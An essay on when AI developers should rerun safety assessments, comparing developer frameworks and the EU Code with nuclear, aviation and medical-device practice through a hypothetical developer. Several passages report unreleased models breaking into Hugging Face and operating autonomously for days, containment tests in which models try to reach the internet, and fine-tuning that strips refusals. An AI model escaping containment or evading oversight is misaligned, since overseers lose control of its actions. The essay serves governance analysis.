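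*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model of companies that adopt AI. In the model, a company that doesn't bear the full loss from a security breach deploys more AI than is best for society.

Competition can make this worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two racing developers who would be hurt equally by a catastrophe, whoever caused it. Each developer would face the same loss whether it led or followed, so the loss cancels out and doesn't affect when they deploy. The model simplifies real developers' reputations and legal duties, but the mechanism is plausible. The paper proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and get it back only once the system has proved safe, which would put part of L back into each developer's own calculation.

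### Fixed thresholds and precaution

The rule relies on several numbers that managers can dispute just when they most want to release. At p = 2% Tern should run the quick test, but a manager in a hurry only has to argue p down to 0.8% to avoid it. A fixed threshold is harder to get around. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting limits in advance makes companies more likely to act on their risk estimates and less able to talk themselves into accepting a higher risk.

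People also depart from calculated thresholds without commercial pressure. For one form of tuberculosis, calculations suggest that doctors should treat a patient once the probability of disease is about 2% to 3%. According to de Rooij and colleagues, most doctors say they would wait until it reached 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm from an unnecessary treatment than about harm from a disease they failed to treat. A manager might likewise dread the visible losses from a cancelled launch more than the uncertain harm from a dangerous one.

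Defenders of precaution go further and argue that if nobody can estimate p and the harm could be permanent, the developer should hold the model back until it has shown that the model is safe. Provisional classification applies a milder version of this to safeguards. The argument for holding back is strong when L is enormous and W is only a few weeks' delay.

However, neither approach avoids the trade-off. Without a test, the rule is to hold back when p is above W/L. If a regulator forbids release above p = 0.1% and holding back costs 30, the limit makes sense only if the loss is about 30,000. A precautionary rule that required proof of zero risk would block every model, including one that hospitals could use to find security holes in their own networks. Any workable version must accept some risk, and Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the limit must weigh harms against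 benefits and the cost of safety measures.

It is better to make that trade-off once, early and in writing than to repeat it before every launch. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because testers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. They see regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the underlying risk limits, which makes sense given who is harmed by mistakes. Tern's managers chose a threshold of 20% on its break-in exercise, and they should be able to explain what loss they had in mind and who would bear it.

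## How AI developers and the EU Code combine stored and fresh assessments

A danger threshold of 20% is useful only if someone runs the break-in exercise on the new model. Developers therefore also need *triggers*, stated events or quantities that require a fresh assessment. Between triggers, they rely on stored results. The EU Code and the developers' own safety frameworks all combine stored and fresh assessments in this way, but they use different triggers.

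Tern 2 shows how much the choice matters. Suppose it is August, four months after Tern finished assessing Tern 1. The extra programming practice took a fifth as much computing power as Tern 1's original training. In a first automated run using the old harness, Tern 2 completed the break-in exercise in 6 of 50 attempts (12%), twice Tern 1's rate.

### Light tests and full assessments under the EU Code

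A developer that signs the Code must write a safety framework that lists and justifies the *trigger points* at which it will run light evaluations. Measure 1.2 lets developers define these points by time, computing power used in training or in use, stage of development, who has access, or affordances. The light evaluations can be fully automated and, unlike the benchmarks in an Appendix 2 comparison, don't have to meet the Code's quality rules for evaluations. The developer broadens its assessment, deepens it or starts a full one, depending on what it learns from these evaluations, monitoring and incident reports.

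A full assessment has four steps. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this at least before it puts a model on the market and whenever Measure 7.6 requires an updated report. An update may be due because of a change to the model, a change in its use, a serious incident or the six-monthly schedule for the most capable models. The developer can reuse earlier findings that are still appropriate.

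Tern's trigger point might be the day its engineers first gave Tern 2 command access. The score of 12% would be a good reason to investigate further, and a full assessment is due before the launch in any case. Tern could reuse its practice network and perhaps its findings on weapons, but it would need new results on break-ins and on the filter. The spring assessment took eight weeks, so Tern would probably miss its release date.

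Tern itself decides where to put the trigger points, which results are worrying and which old findings are still appropriate. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its adoption, so it can at least see what Tern has chosen.

The light tests may miss a dangerous model. Suppose Tern makes ten break-in attempts at each trigger point and investigates if three or more succeed. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fall below that threshold in 38% of such tests. It would do so in three independent tests in a row only about 6% of the time, but three tests in the same outdated harness wouldn't be independent. Since a full assessment comes before release, a miss matters most when Tern's staff use the model before then.

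Trigger points can also become outdated. Developers must review their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think a framework no longer works. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold between annual reviews. Samwald and colleagues partly allow for this by requiring developers to forecast when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. If a model reached that tier much sooner than forecast, that would be a good reason to move the trigger points.

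### OpenAI's automated evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before deployment, every covered model goes through automated tests called *scalable evaluations*. These have an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the High or Critical threshold. *Deep dives* are slower studies, such as laboratory trials, probing by experts or work by outside evaluators, that check the automated results.

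OpenAI stores two kinds of document: a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that threshold. This includes an old model whose conditions of use have changed so much that its reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most deployments may need few new ones and little new stress-testing.

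Tern 2's memory and command access would bring it under these rules. But a manager who wanted to avoid them could point to a footnote under which a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. Tern 2 started from the weights of Tern 1, which was below the company's threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, settles such disputes. It also reads the test results and decides whether to order a deep dive. It sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision under the oversight of a board committee.

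If Tern's indicative threshold were 15%, the group could respond to the score of 12% by recommending no further action. Suppose the automated tests catch 80% of dangerous models, and deep dives catch 95% of those they examine. If only models that fail the automated tests get a deep dive, the two together catch 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of dangerous models, fewer than the automated tests alone. Tern could raise this to about 81% by also ordering deep dives on a random quarter of the models that passed. OpenAI promises "periodic deeper dives" to validate its automated tests, but the framework doesn't specify how often they will happen.

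OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that after the company's first warning about Astra's cyber capability, it gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations. It concluded that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported this on 18 August, after the warning about Astra and a break-in by another unreleased OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version by early December, so the April 2025 text remains in place. In that text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra apparently reached that level before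 the update.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says the older document is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The older document's wording has already caused a dispute about one trigger. The document requires protections against a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own initiative, before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply these protections to GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that the protections apply only when a model can also operate independently for long periods, which it said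 Codex had not been shown to do. Both readings are possible because the framework mentions long-range autonomy where it describes the risk, but not where it lists the required safeguards. The models that broke into Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days, so they would seem to meet even OpenAI's stricter condition.

### From computing power to a calendar at Anthropic

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied largely on *effective compute*, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. A new model needed a comprehensive assessment when effective compute had risen by a factor of four. For example, a developer would reach that threshold by doubling its computing power and using new methods that made each unit twice as productive. Tern 2, at 1.2 times Tern 1, would have been well below it. The policy also had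 a time-based trigger, so a company in Tern's position could not have put off the assessment forever.

Version 3.0 replaced this scheme with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a discussion of how the new model changes the last report's analysis, for instance in the system card. The last report is the stored assessment, and the discussion is a fresh supplement to it. Anthropic decides whether a model is different enough to need a discussion.

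Suppose Tern published such a report in May and must publish the next by November. In August, its managers could argue that a rise from 6% to 12% is not significant and release Tern 2 without discussion. Most of the added danger comes from the command access, which a comparison of capabilities might leave out.

On a six-month schedule, the latest report will be about three months old at a typical release. At AISI's estimated rate, the cyber tasks that models can handle become 1.6 times as long in three months and 2.4 times as long in six. But one advantage of a fixed schedule over a compute trigger is that it applies even when the developer trains nothing new. A November report would have to account for better attack tools that users had built for Tern 1 since May.

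### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. The company also runs early-warning evaluations, with alert thresholds below the critical levels. The gap has to be wide enough to cover the progress that models could make before the next test. Tern could set its own alert like this:

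alert threshold = danger threshold − g × t − e

where g is the expected monthly rise in the score, t is the number of months between tests and e is an allowance for measurement error. Scores rose by six points in four months between Tern 1 and Tern 2, so g is 1.5. With tests every three months and an allowance of five points, the alert threshold is 20 − 4.5 − 5 = 10.5%. Tern 2's 12% would set off the alert, although it would have passed an indicative threshold of 15%.

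The method works only if progress is fairly smooth. Mythos Preview succeeded six times in the cyberattack exercise that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 failed all ten times. No alert threshold could have left enough margin for a rise that large. The alert also covers only a known danger measured by a known test, so Tern would need a separate alert for any change in how the model tends to behave.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

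A safety case shows which decisions depend on which test results, unlike a file of the results alone. In other industries, organisations typically write the case before a system goes into service and revise it by hand, which is expensive. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic" safety cases for AI, using methods from self-driving cars. The developer links claims in the safety case to measurable indicators. When an indicator changes, partly automated software flags the claims that need attention. They demonstrated the idea on a safety case template for cyber risk.

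Tern's case for its chat service might rest on three claims: the model succeeds in fewer than 20% of break-ins, the filter blocks at least 95% of harmful requests, and users cannot run commands through the service. Tern 2's score has an uncertainty range of 6% to 24%, so the software would flag the first claim. The plan to sell command access would contradict the third claim. It would also undermine the second, because Tern only tested the filter on typed requests. Tern would then know which evidence to replace. But indicators only cover claims that are in the case, and a case written for a chatbot might contain nothing about a model that damages a customer's network by accident.

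OpenAI wants to use such documents earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Full safety cases remain a goal for OpenAI, because each new level of capability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

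Under a rule like this, Tern would have had to make its case before giving Tern 2 more programming practice, well before setting a release date. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also had teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet from inside its isolated training systems. These attempts continually provide fresh evidence about the claim that containment works. However, OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, so the group may not review some of them.

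### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights are public, have to settle all of this before release. In November 2026 Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, published a proposal for such models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, the later training that shapes its behaviour, its architecture, what it can do with tools or as an agent, or its release mode (hosted or downloadable, for example). These changes are called "delta evaluation triggers". Tern 2 meets at least two of them, since Tern trained it on new programming data and plans to sell it with new tools. Publishing the weights would itself be a third.

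The release mode matters because the filter on a hosted model doesn't come with the downloaded weights, and a small number of harmful training examples can undo the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore want evaluators to fine-tune the model for misuse themselves and judge the most dangerous version that someone else could make. They also recommend lower danger thresholds than for hosted models. A developer would release a green-zone model in full, restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and suspend a red-zone one. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

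Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't recall them or see how people use them. A new assessment six months later might show that the model belongs in the red zone, but by then the developer could only warn people and help them defend themselves. People who modify the model may have no duty to test it again, because under the EU rules they take on a developer's duties only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Tse and colleagues add that small increases in risk from one release to the next can accumulate, so they advise developers to review the total periodically.

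### What each kind of trigger misses

| Trigger | What it misses | Would it catch Tern 2 in August? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | New tools, new users and abilities that need little extra training | No, 1.2 times Tern 1 is far below a fourfold trigger |
| Time | Changes between two dates | No, the next report is due in November |
| Measured capability | Propensities, and abilities that the test doesn't bring out | Yes with an alert at 10.5%, no with one at 15% |
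| Incidents | Dangers that haven't yet caused visible harm | No, it has no customers yet |

A developer can easily record how much computing power it has used, and managers have little room to dispute the figure. But computing power has become a poorer guide to a model's capabilities. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A trigger based on capabilities is more closely tied to the danger, but it can't work alone, because someone still has to decide when to test for them.

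Incidents can expose weaknesses that nobody was testing for. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment. OpenAI would not have learned from a higher score on a hacking test that its containment could fail. But with incidents, the harm happens before the developer learns of the weakness. If a fault in a model causes two incidents a month and people report one in four, the developer will wait two months on average for the first report, by which time the fault will have caused about four incidents.

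On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To locate the thresholds, OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

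perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of pieces of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

As a trigger, perplexity shares some of the weaknesses of computing power. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. Tern 2's perplexity would also be the same with and without command access.

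Tern could combine the triggers and retest when the first one occurs. The rule might require a quick test after three months, a doubling of effective compute, a score above the alert threshold, any change in tools or release mode, or any serious incident. Some of these tests would be unnecessary. In the figures Tern used to compare its options, five unnecessary quick tests would add up to 15, half the figure for holding Tern 2 back once.

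### Developers' reasons for flexible schedules

Developers have reasonable objections to a rigid timetable for testing. OpenAI says it can now develop and deploy better models more often, so it needs tests that keep up, with deeper studies from time to time. It also regards any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out. A new technique might therefore justify a retest before the scheduled date. Repeating routine tests on weak models also leaves evaluators less time to test strong ones, and the EU Code accordingly matches scrutiny to risk.

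Competition also makes developers reluctant to commit to a long assessment at every step, because they have no guarantee that their rivals will do the same. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anews reports that OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

But most of these reasons support testing more often or in different ways than a schedule requires, rather than having no minimum. A developer could promise a full assessment at least every six months and still add tests whenever it learned something new. Only the argument about competition counts against the minimum itself, and common rules such as the EU Code are a better answer to that than letting each company choose its own schedule.

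### How firmly developers commit themselves

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured how much 12 developers commit to in their frameworks. They scored each developer's framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The score for each criterion could range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One or two researchers made the first assessment, and two others reviewed every score for consistency.

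Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best commitment on each criterion from its peers would have scored 54%, so developers could make up much of the shortfall without scientific advances.

Anthropic scored 100% on evaluation frequency because its policy at the time specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power. It replaced that rule in February 2026, so the score does not apply to its current policy. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the 12 developers scored 10% or less because they did not commit to a regular schedule.

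Most frameworks also barely covered changes outside the model. Ten developers scored 10% or less on tracking outside risk factors, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways to draw out a model's abilities. Nine scored 10% or less on monitoring for new kinds of risk after release. A developer with these gaps could keep using a stored assessment after outside changes had made it obsolete.

Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the frameworks, so a careful company with a vague document could score lower than a careless one with a detailed document. xAI, for example, had promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results usually appear. The researchers also gave lower scores for wording such as "may consider", so their method penalises flexibility by design. They work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company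 in third place. Even so, an outsider would probably struggle to hold a developer to a schedule it never stated.

### Changes to the rules between versions

A promise to retest also depends on the developer not quietly changing it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about it. The share they would miss is the *silent revision rate*:

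strict rate = (S + P) / M and lenient rate = S / M

Developers had published an account of the changes for eight pairs, which contained 392 material changes. In those accounts, they didn't identify 118 of the changes at all, and for another 134 they named the commitment or its general type but not what changed. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was therefore 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the first, was 30%.

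Anthropic's move to Risk Reports was part of its largest policy revision, which made 86 material changes. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening some commitments, but its account left out 58 of the changes by a strict measure and 27 by a lenient one. One of the unmentioned changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one critical level as "substantially accelerating" AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It later removed the number and the dates, while its announcement described the levels as "sharpened". Without a number, outsiders can't easily tell whether an alert threshold is far enough below the critical level.

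Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Developers failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share of weakenings would fall to about 48%, so the 75% figure doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

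Language models did the first pass of the coding and all the checks on it, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models were versions of Claude, whose developer is one of the companies in the study. They agreed well on whether a commitment had changed but less well on whether the developer had announced it clearly, so the lenient rate is the safer figure. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, and people who write a summary may simply describe the main themes and miss the details.

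The EU Code requires a changelog describing how and why a framework has changed, but Zhu points out that a general description can satisfy this rule. He proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the text would also show every change, though readers would have to find the important ones themselves. Anthropic published such a copy when it moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework. The copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left two of them unclear or unmentioned.

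Developers also replaced nine files with altered text under the same version label or web address, and at least two of the replacements contained material changes. A hospital that buys an AI system because its developer promised regular retesting should therefore keep a dated copy of the promise.

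## How nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices divide the work

AI developers have been writing rules for retesting for only a few years. Nuclear operators, aircraft engineers and makers of medical software have longer experience deciding what to store and what to assess afresh, and each field stores something different. Nuclear operators store a model of how accidents happen and recalculate the risk when equipment changes. A collision-avoidance system stores advice worked out in advance and measures only where the aircraft are. Makers of medical AI can store permission for a future change, along with the test that the change must pass.

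### Taking a pump out of service at a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants have spare pumps, valves and generators, so operators can repair one while another stands by. The plant has less protection during the repair, and operators need to know how much less. They start from a *probabilistic safety assessment*, a model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to damage the reactor core and how likely each combination is.

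The quickest method is to look up the planned repair in a table of configurations that engineers analysed earlier. But a plant with 30 important components has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, so operators may well face a case that isn't in the table.

A second method uses a stored list of accident combinations, known as *minimal cut sets*. Each contains just enough failures to damage the core, so preventing any one of them would prevent the accident. The program adds up their frequencies:

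R ≈ Σₖ fₖ × Πᵢ pᵢ

R is the expected number of core-damage accidents a year, fₖ is the frequency of the event that starts combination k, and the pᵢ are the probabilities of the other failures in that combination. If a pump is out of service, the program sets its failure probability to 1 and adds up the list again.

The third method is to solve the whole model again with the pump marked as unavailable. *Risk monitors* are software that tracks a plant's risk as its configuration changes. Operators first used them in 1988 and had more than 110 by the end of 2003, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019).

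### How a stored list goes wrong

A full model can produce an enormous number of combinations, so engineers discard those whose frequency falls below a cut-off. This *truncation* does little harm while the plant stays in its normal state. The invented example below uses a cut-off of 10 accidents per billion years. The figures in brackets are yearly frequencies for the starting events and probabilities for everything else.

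| Combination | Accidents per billion years, normal state | With pump A out |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power fails (0.1), generator fails (0.01), battery fails (0.001) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Grid power fails (0.1), pump A fails (0.001), pump B fails (0.004), operator misses a valve (0.02) | 8 | 8,000 |
| Pipe leaks (0.001), pump A fails (0.001), pump B fails (0.004) | 4 | 4,000 |
| Total from the full model | 1,012 | 13,000 |
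| Total from the stored list | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The stored list contains only the first combination. Its total is about 1% too low in the normal state, which hardly matters, but too low by a factor of 13 when pump A is out of service. The operators would see no increase in risk, because every combination that involves pump A fell below the cut-off.

Taking pump A out of service raises its failure probability from 0.001 to 1, which multiplies the frequency of each combination that includes it by 1,000. Engineers could divide the cut-off by 1,000 to allow for this, but the list of combinations would then be much longer. Solving the model again doesn't require a lower cut-off, because the program sets pump A's failure probability to 1 before it discards any combinations.

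A lower cut-off also doesn't help when the plant changes its operating mode, for example from full power to shutdown, because different accidents become possible. Nuclear Engineering International advises against stored lists in risk monitors for this reason. Operators still need answers quickly, so one product, RiskWatcher, speeds up the calculation by converting the plant's model into a special format beforehand. The slow work of building and converting the model happens once, and the software solves the model afresh each time operators need an answer.

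### Making sure that operators run the calculation

A risk model helps only if operators consult it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1997) reported that its inspectors had found a substantial number of maintenance configurations that operators had not assessed, including some that significantly increased the risk. Under an inspection procedure from NRC (2000), inspectors check that operators assess the risk before they change the plant's configuration for maintenance. If something breaks unexpectedly, operators have to assess the risk promptly, as far as practicable.

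Under another NRC procedure, inspectors also check that operators act when the increase in risk exceeds a set threshold. In the example, the operators might shorten the repair of pump A and postpone any work on pump B.

EPRI, the power industry's research institute, recommends a fixed limit alongside the calculation. Safety functions such as cooling usually have several *trains*, parallel sets of equipment that can each do the job. Under EPRI's limit, operators should never intentionally disable every train of a key safety function at once. The limit still protects the plant when the risk model is wrong.

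### Collision advice worked out before the flight

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of an impending collision between aircraft and advise how to avoid it. A system like this may have only a second between one piece of advice and the next, so its developers did the hard calculations in advance. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu. Its horizontal logic chooses between five pieces of advice: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It works as follows:

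1. Developers describe an encounter by seven quantities. These are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice.
2. They divide the range of each quantity into steps, which gives a grid of 120 million points.
3. At each point, they calculate a score for each piece of advice. They use dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from possible outcomes, and the scores balance the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.
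4. In flight, the system finds the grid point nearest to the actual encounter and gives the advice with the highest score.

In symbols, the advice is

a* = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

where s is the grid point, a is a piece of advice and Q is its stored score. Because sensors are imperfect, the system actually considers several possible positions and weights the scores by how likely each position is.

Using the nearest grid point is a crude form of interpolation. If the table listed distances every 1,000 feet, the system would treat an aircraft 4,600 feet away as 5,000 feet away, and the advice could change abruptly at 4,500 feet. A finer grid would reduce the error, but halving the step size for all six quantities other than the previous advice would make the table 64 times as large.

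The table also covers only one other aircraft. If there are more, the system looks up each one separately, then adds the scores or uses only those for the most dangerous aircraft. This is the kind of join that Reynolds warns about, since the stored results don't cover three aircraft affecting one another. When Julian and colleagues simulated ten aircraft, all of them passed at least 5,564 feet apart, but that was a single example.

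### Compressing the table

The horizontal table still took up more than 2 gigabytes after developers had thinned it out, which was too much for the certified aircraft computers of the time. Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores in 2.4 megabytes. The network's advice differed from the table's at 2.02% of grid points, or about 2.4 million of them.

Ordinary training methods treat all errors in the scores alike, although a small error can swap the best and second-best advice. The researchers therefore penalized the network more when it scored the best advice too low or other advice too high. This raised the share of turns that the network reproduced correctly from 72–74% to 90–94%.

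The network needed 50 times as long as the table to produce advice, so the researchers replaced it with 45 smaller ones, each for a different part of the table. They then simulated 10 million encounters:

| Version | Near collisions | Chance of reversing its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 2.70% |
| First set of small networks | 1,846 | 4.75% |
| After the first correction | 1,564 | 4.35% |
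| After the second correction | 1,451 | 3.14% |

The first set of neural networks had 25% more near collisions than the table. One cause was an abrupt drop in the table's scores, which discourages the system from ending an alert while two aircraft are still converging. Neural networks represent smooth changes better than sudden ones, and the first set had blurred the drop. The researchers removed the drop from the training data and applied it afterwards with a formula.

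The other cause was the adjustments the system makes to the scores after looking them up, partly to avoid ending strong turns too early. The networks had exaggerated the gap between the best and second-best advice, so these adjustments changed their advice less often than they should have. The researchers fixed this by accounting for the adjustments during training.

The final version had 21 fewer near collisions than the table. If the two sets of simulations were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 54, so this is evidence that the networks are about as safe as the table, not that they are safer. The 374 extra near collisions in the first version are far too many to be due to chance.

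These results show why a developer should measure approximation error in two ways. Comparing advice at each grid point shows how often the network disagrees with the table, but 2% disagreement could be harmless or could fall mostly in dangerous encounters. Simulating whole encounters shows how much the disagreements matter. The network can also be better than the table between grid points, because its scores change smoothly where the table's scores jump.

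Simulations can't cover every possible encounter, so Julian and colleagues suggested using Reluplex, an algorithm that searches for an input that makes a neural network break a stated rule, such as always giving an alert when another aircraft is close. If a complete search finds none, the rule holds for every input it covers. As of 2018, when they wrote, no certified, safety-critical aircraft system had used neural networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table instead as a network of yes-or-no tests, and includes a strategy for verifying it. Neither method would correct a mistake in the original table.

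### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must normally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for AI software, which developers expect to keep retraining. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*.

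FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). In the plan, the maker describes the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

The maker can then make a listed change without a new submission, provided it follows the agreed methods. Under FDA's December 2024 edition, if a change isn't in the plan, the maker has to work out under the ordinary rules whether the change needs a new submission. A listed change will probably need one if the maker departs from the agreed methods or misses a pass mark. Selling a device that departs from its plan can be illegal, and FDA may seize the device.

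A plan can include retraining on new data, new kinds of input, or better performance for a particular group of patients, but it can't change the device's intended use. FDA also recommends that makers list only a few specific changes that they can test, so a general entry such as "future improvements" would not be acceptable.

### An update to lung-scan software

Fibresolve is software that analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA (2025) cleared a change plan for it on 7 November 2025. Under the plan, the maker, Imvaria, may alter the model's architecture, add training data, and add inputs such as the patient's age, as long as it keeps the original inputs. Each new version must perform about as well as the previous one, or better.

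*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested an update under this plan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If these are missing, the software uses version 1, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients in the study.

The new version had to show, allowing for statistical uncertainty, that it was no more than ten percentage points worse than the old one. It correctly identified 44.6% of the patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for version 1. The 95% range for the difference was −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the update passed easily. The study doesn't show that version 2 is better, since the improvement amounts to 3 of the 83 patients with the disease. (Imvaria's chief executive is one of the authors.)

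Small losses could still add up from one version to the next, as the increases in Tern's break-in scores did, but Imvaria's plan limits the total with fixed minimums. The software must identify more than 30% of patients who have the disease and clear more than 80% of those who don't.

The fresh test used patient records from a collection assembled between 2005 and 2018. It compares the two versions fairly, but it can't show how either would perform if scanners or patients had changed since then.

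Few makers use these plans. Researchers found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers don't know why. One possible reason is that makers find it hard to specify future changes, even for a product with one narrow purpose.

### The three fields compared

| | Nuclear plant | ACAS Xu | Medical AI with a change plan |
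|---|---|---|---|
| Stored part | Model of possible accidents | Scores for each piece of advice | Permitted changes and their tests |
| Fresh part | Solution for the current equipment | Position and speed of the aircraft | Test of the new version |
| Tested range | Equipment and operating modes in the model | Grid of seven quantities | Listed changes within the intended use |
| Measure of approximation error | Difference between the stored list and a new solution | Changed advice, near collisions in simulation | Difference from the previous version on the same patients |
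| Response outside the range | New analysis, with some configurations forbidden | Combined scores when there are several aircraft | Ordinary rules, often a new submission |

Much of the difference comes from how much time each field has to decide. A plant's operators can usually postpone a repair while they calculate, and a device maker can keep selling the old version while FDA reviews a new one. An aircraft avoiding a collision can't wait, so the developers of ACAS Xu had to make their table cover every encounter they could foresee. Before a release, AI developers can mostly wait for a new assessment, as device makers do, even when a launch date makes the decision feel urgent.

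The nuclear measure of error misses any accident that nobody put in the model. A new solution of the model shows what the stored list left out, but the solution and the list both come from that model. The aircraft and medical device measures partly avoid this problem, because simulated encounters and patient records test the product against cases that its developers didn't use to build it.

### What general-purpose AI can borrow

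The problem with stored accident lists also applies to AI. Suppose Tern considered a scenario in the spring in which its model damages a customer's network, and dismissed it because only one user in 1,000 would connect the chatbot to a tool that runs commands. If Tern now gives every customer such a tool, the scenario could become up to 1,000 times as likely, but it won't appear in the spring file. Tern should keep its dismissed scenarios, record the assumption that made each one negligible, and review them whenever an assumption changes.

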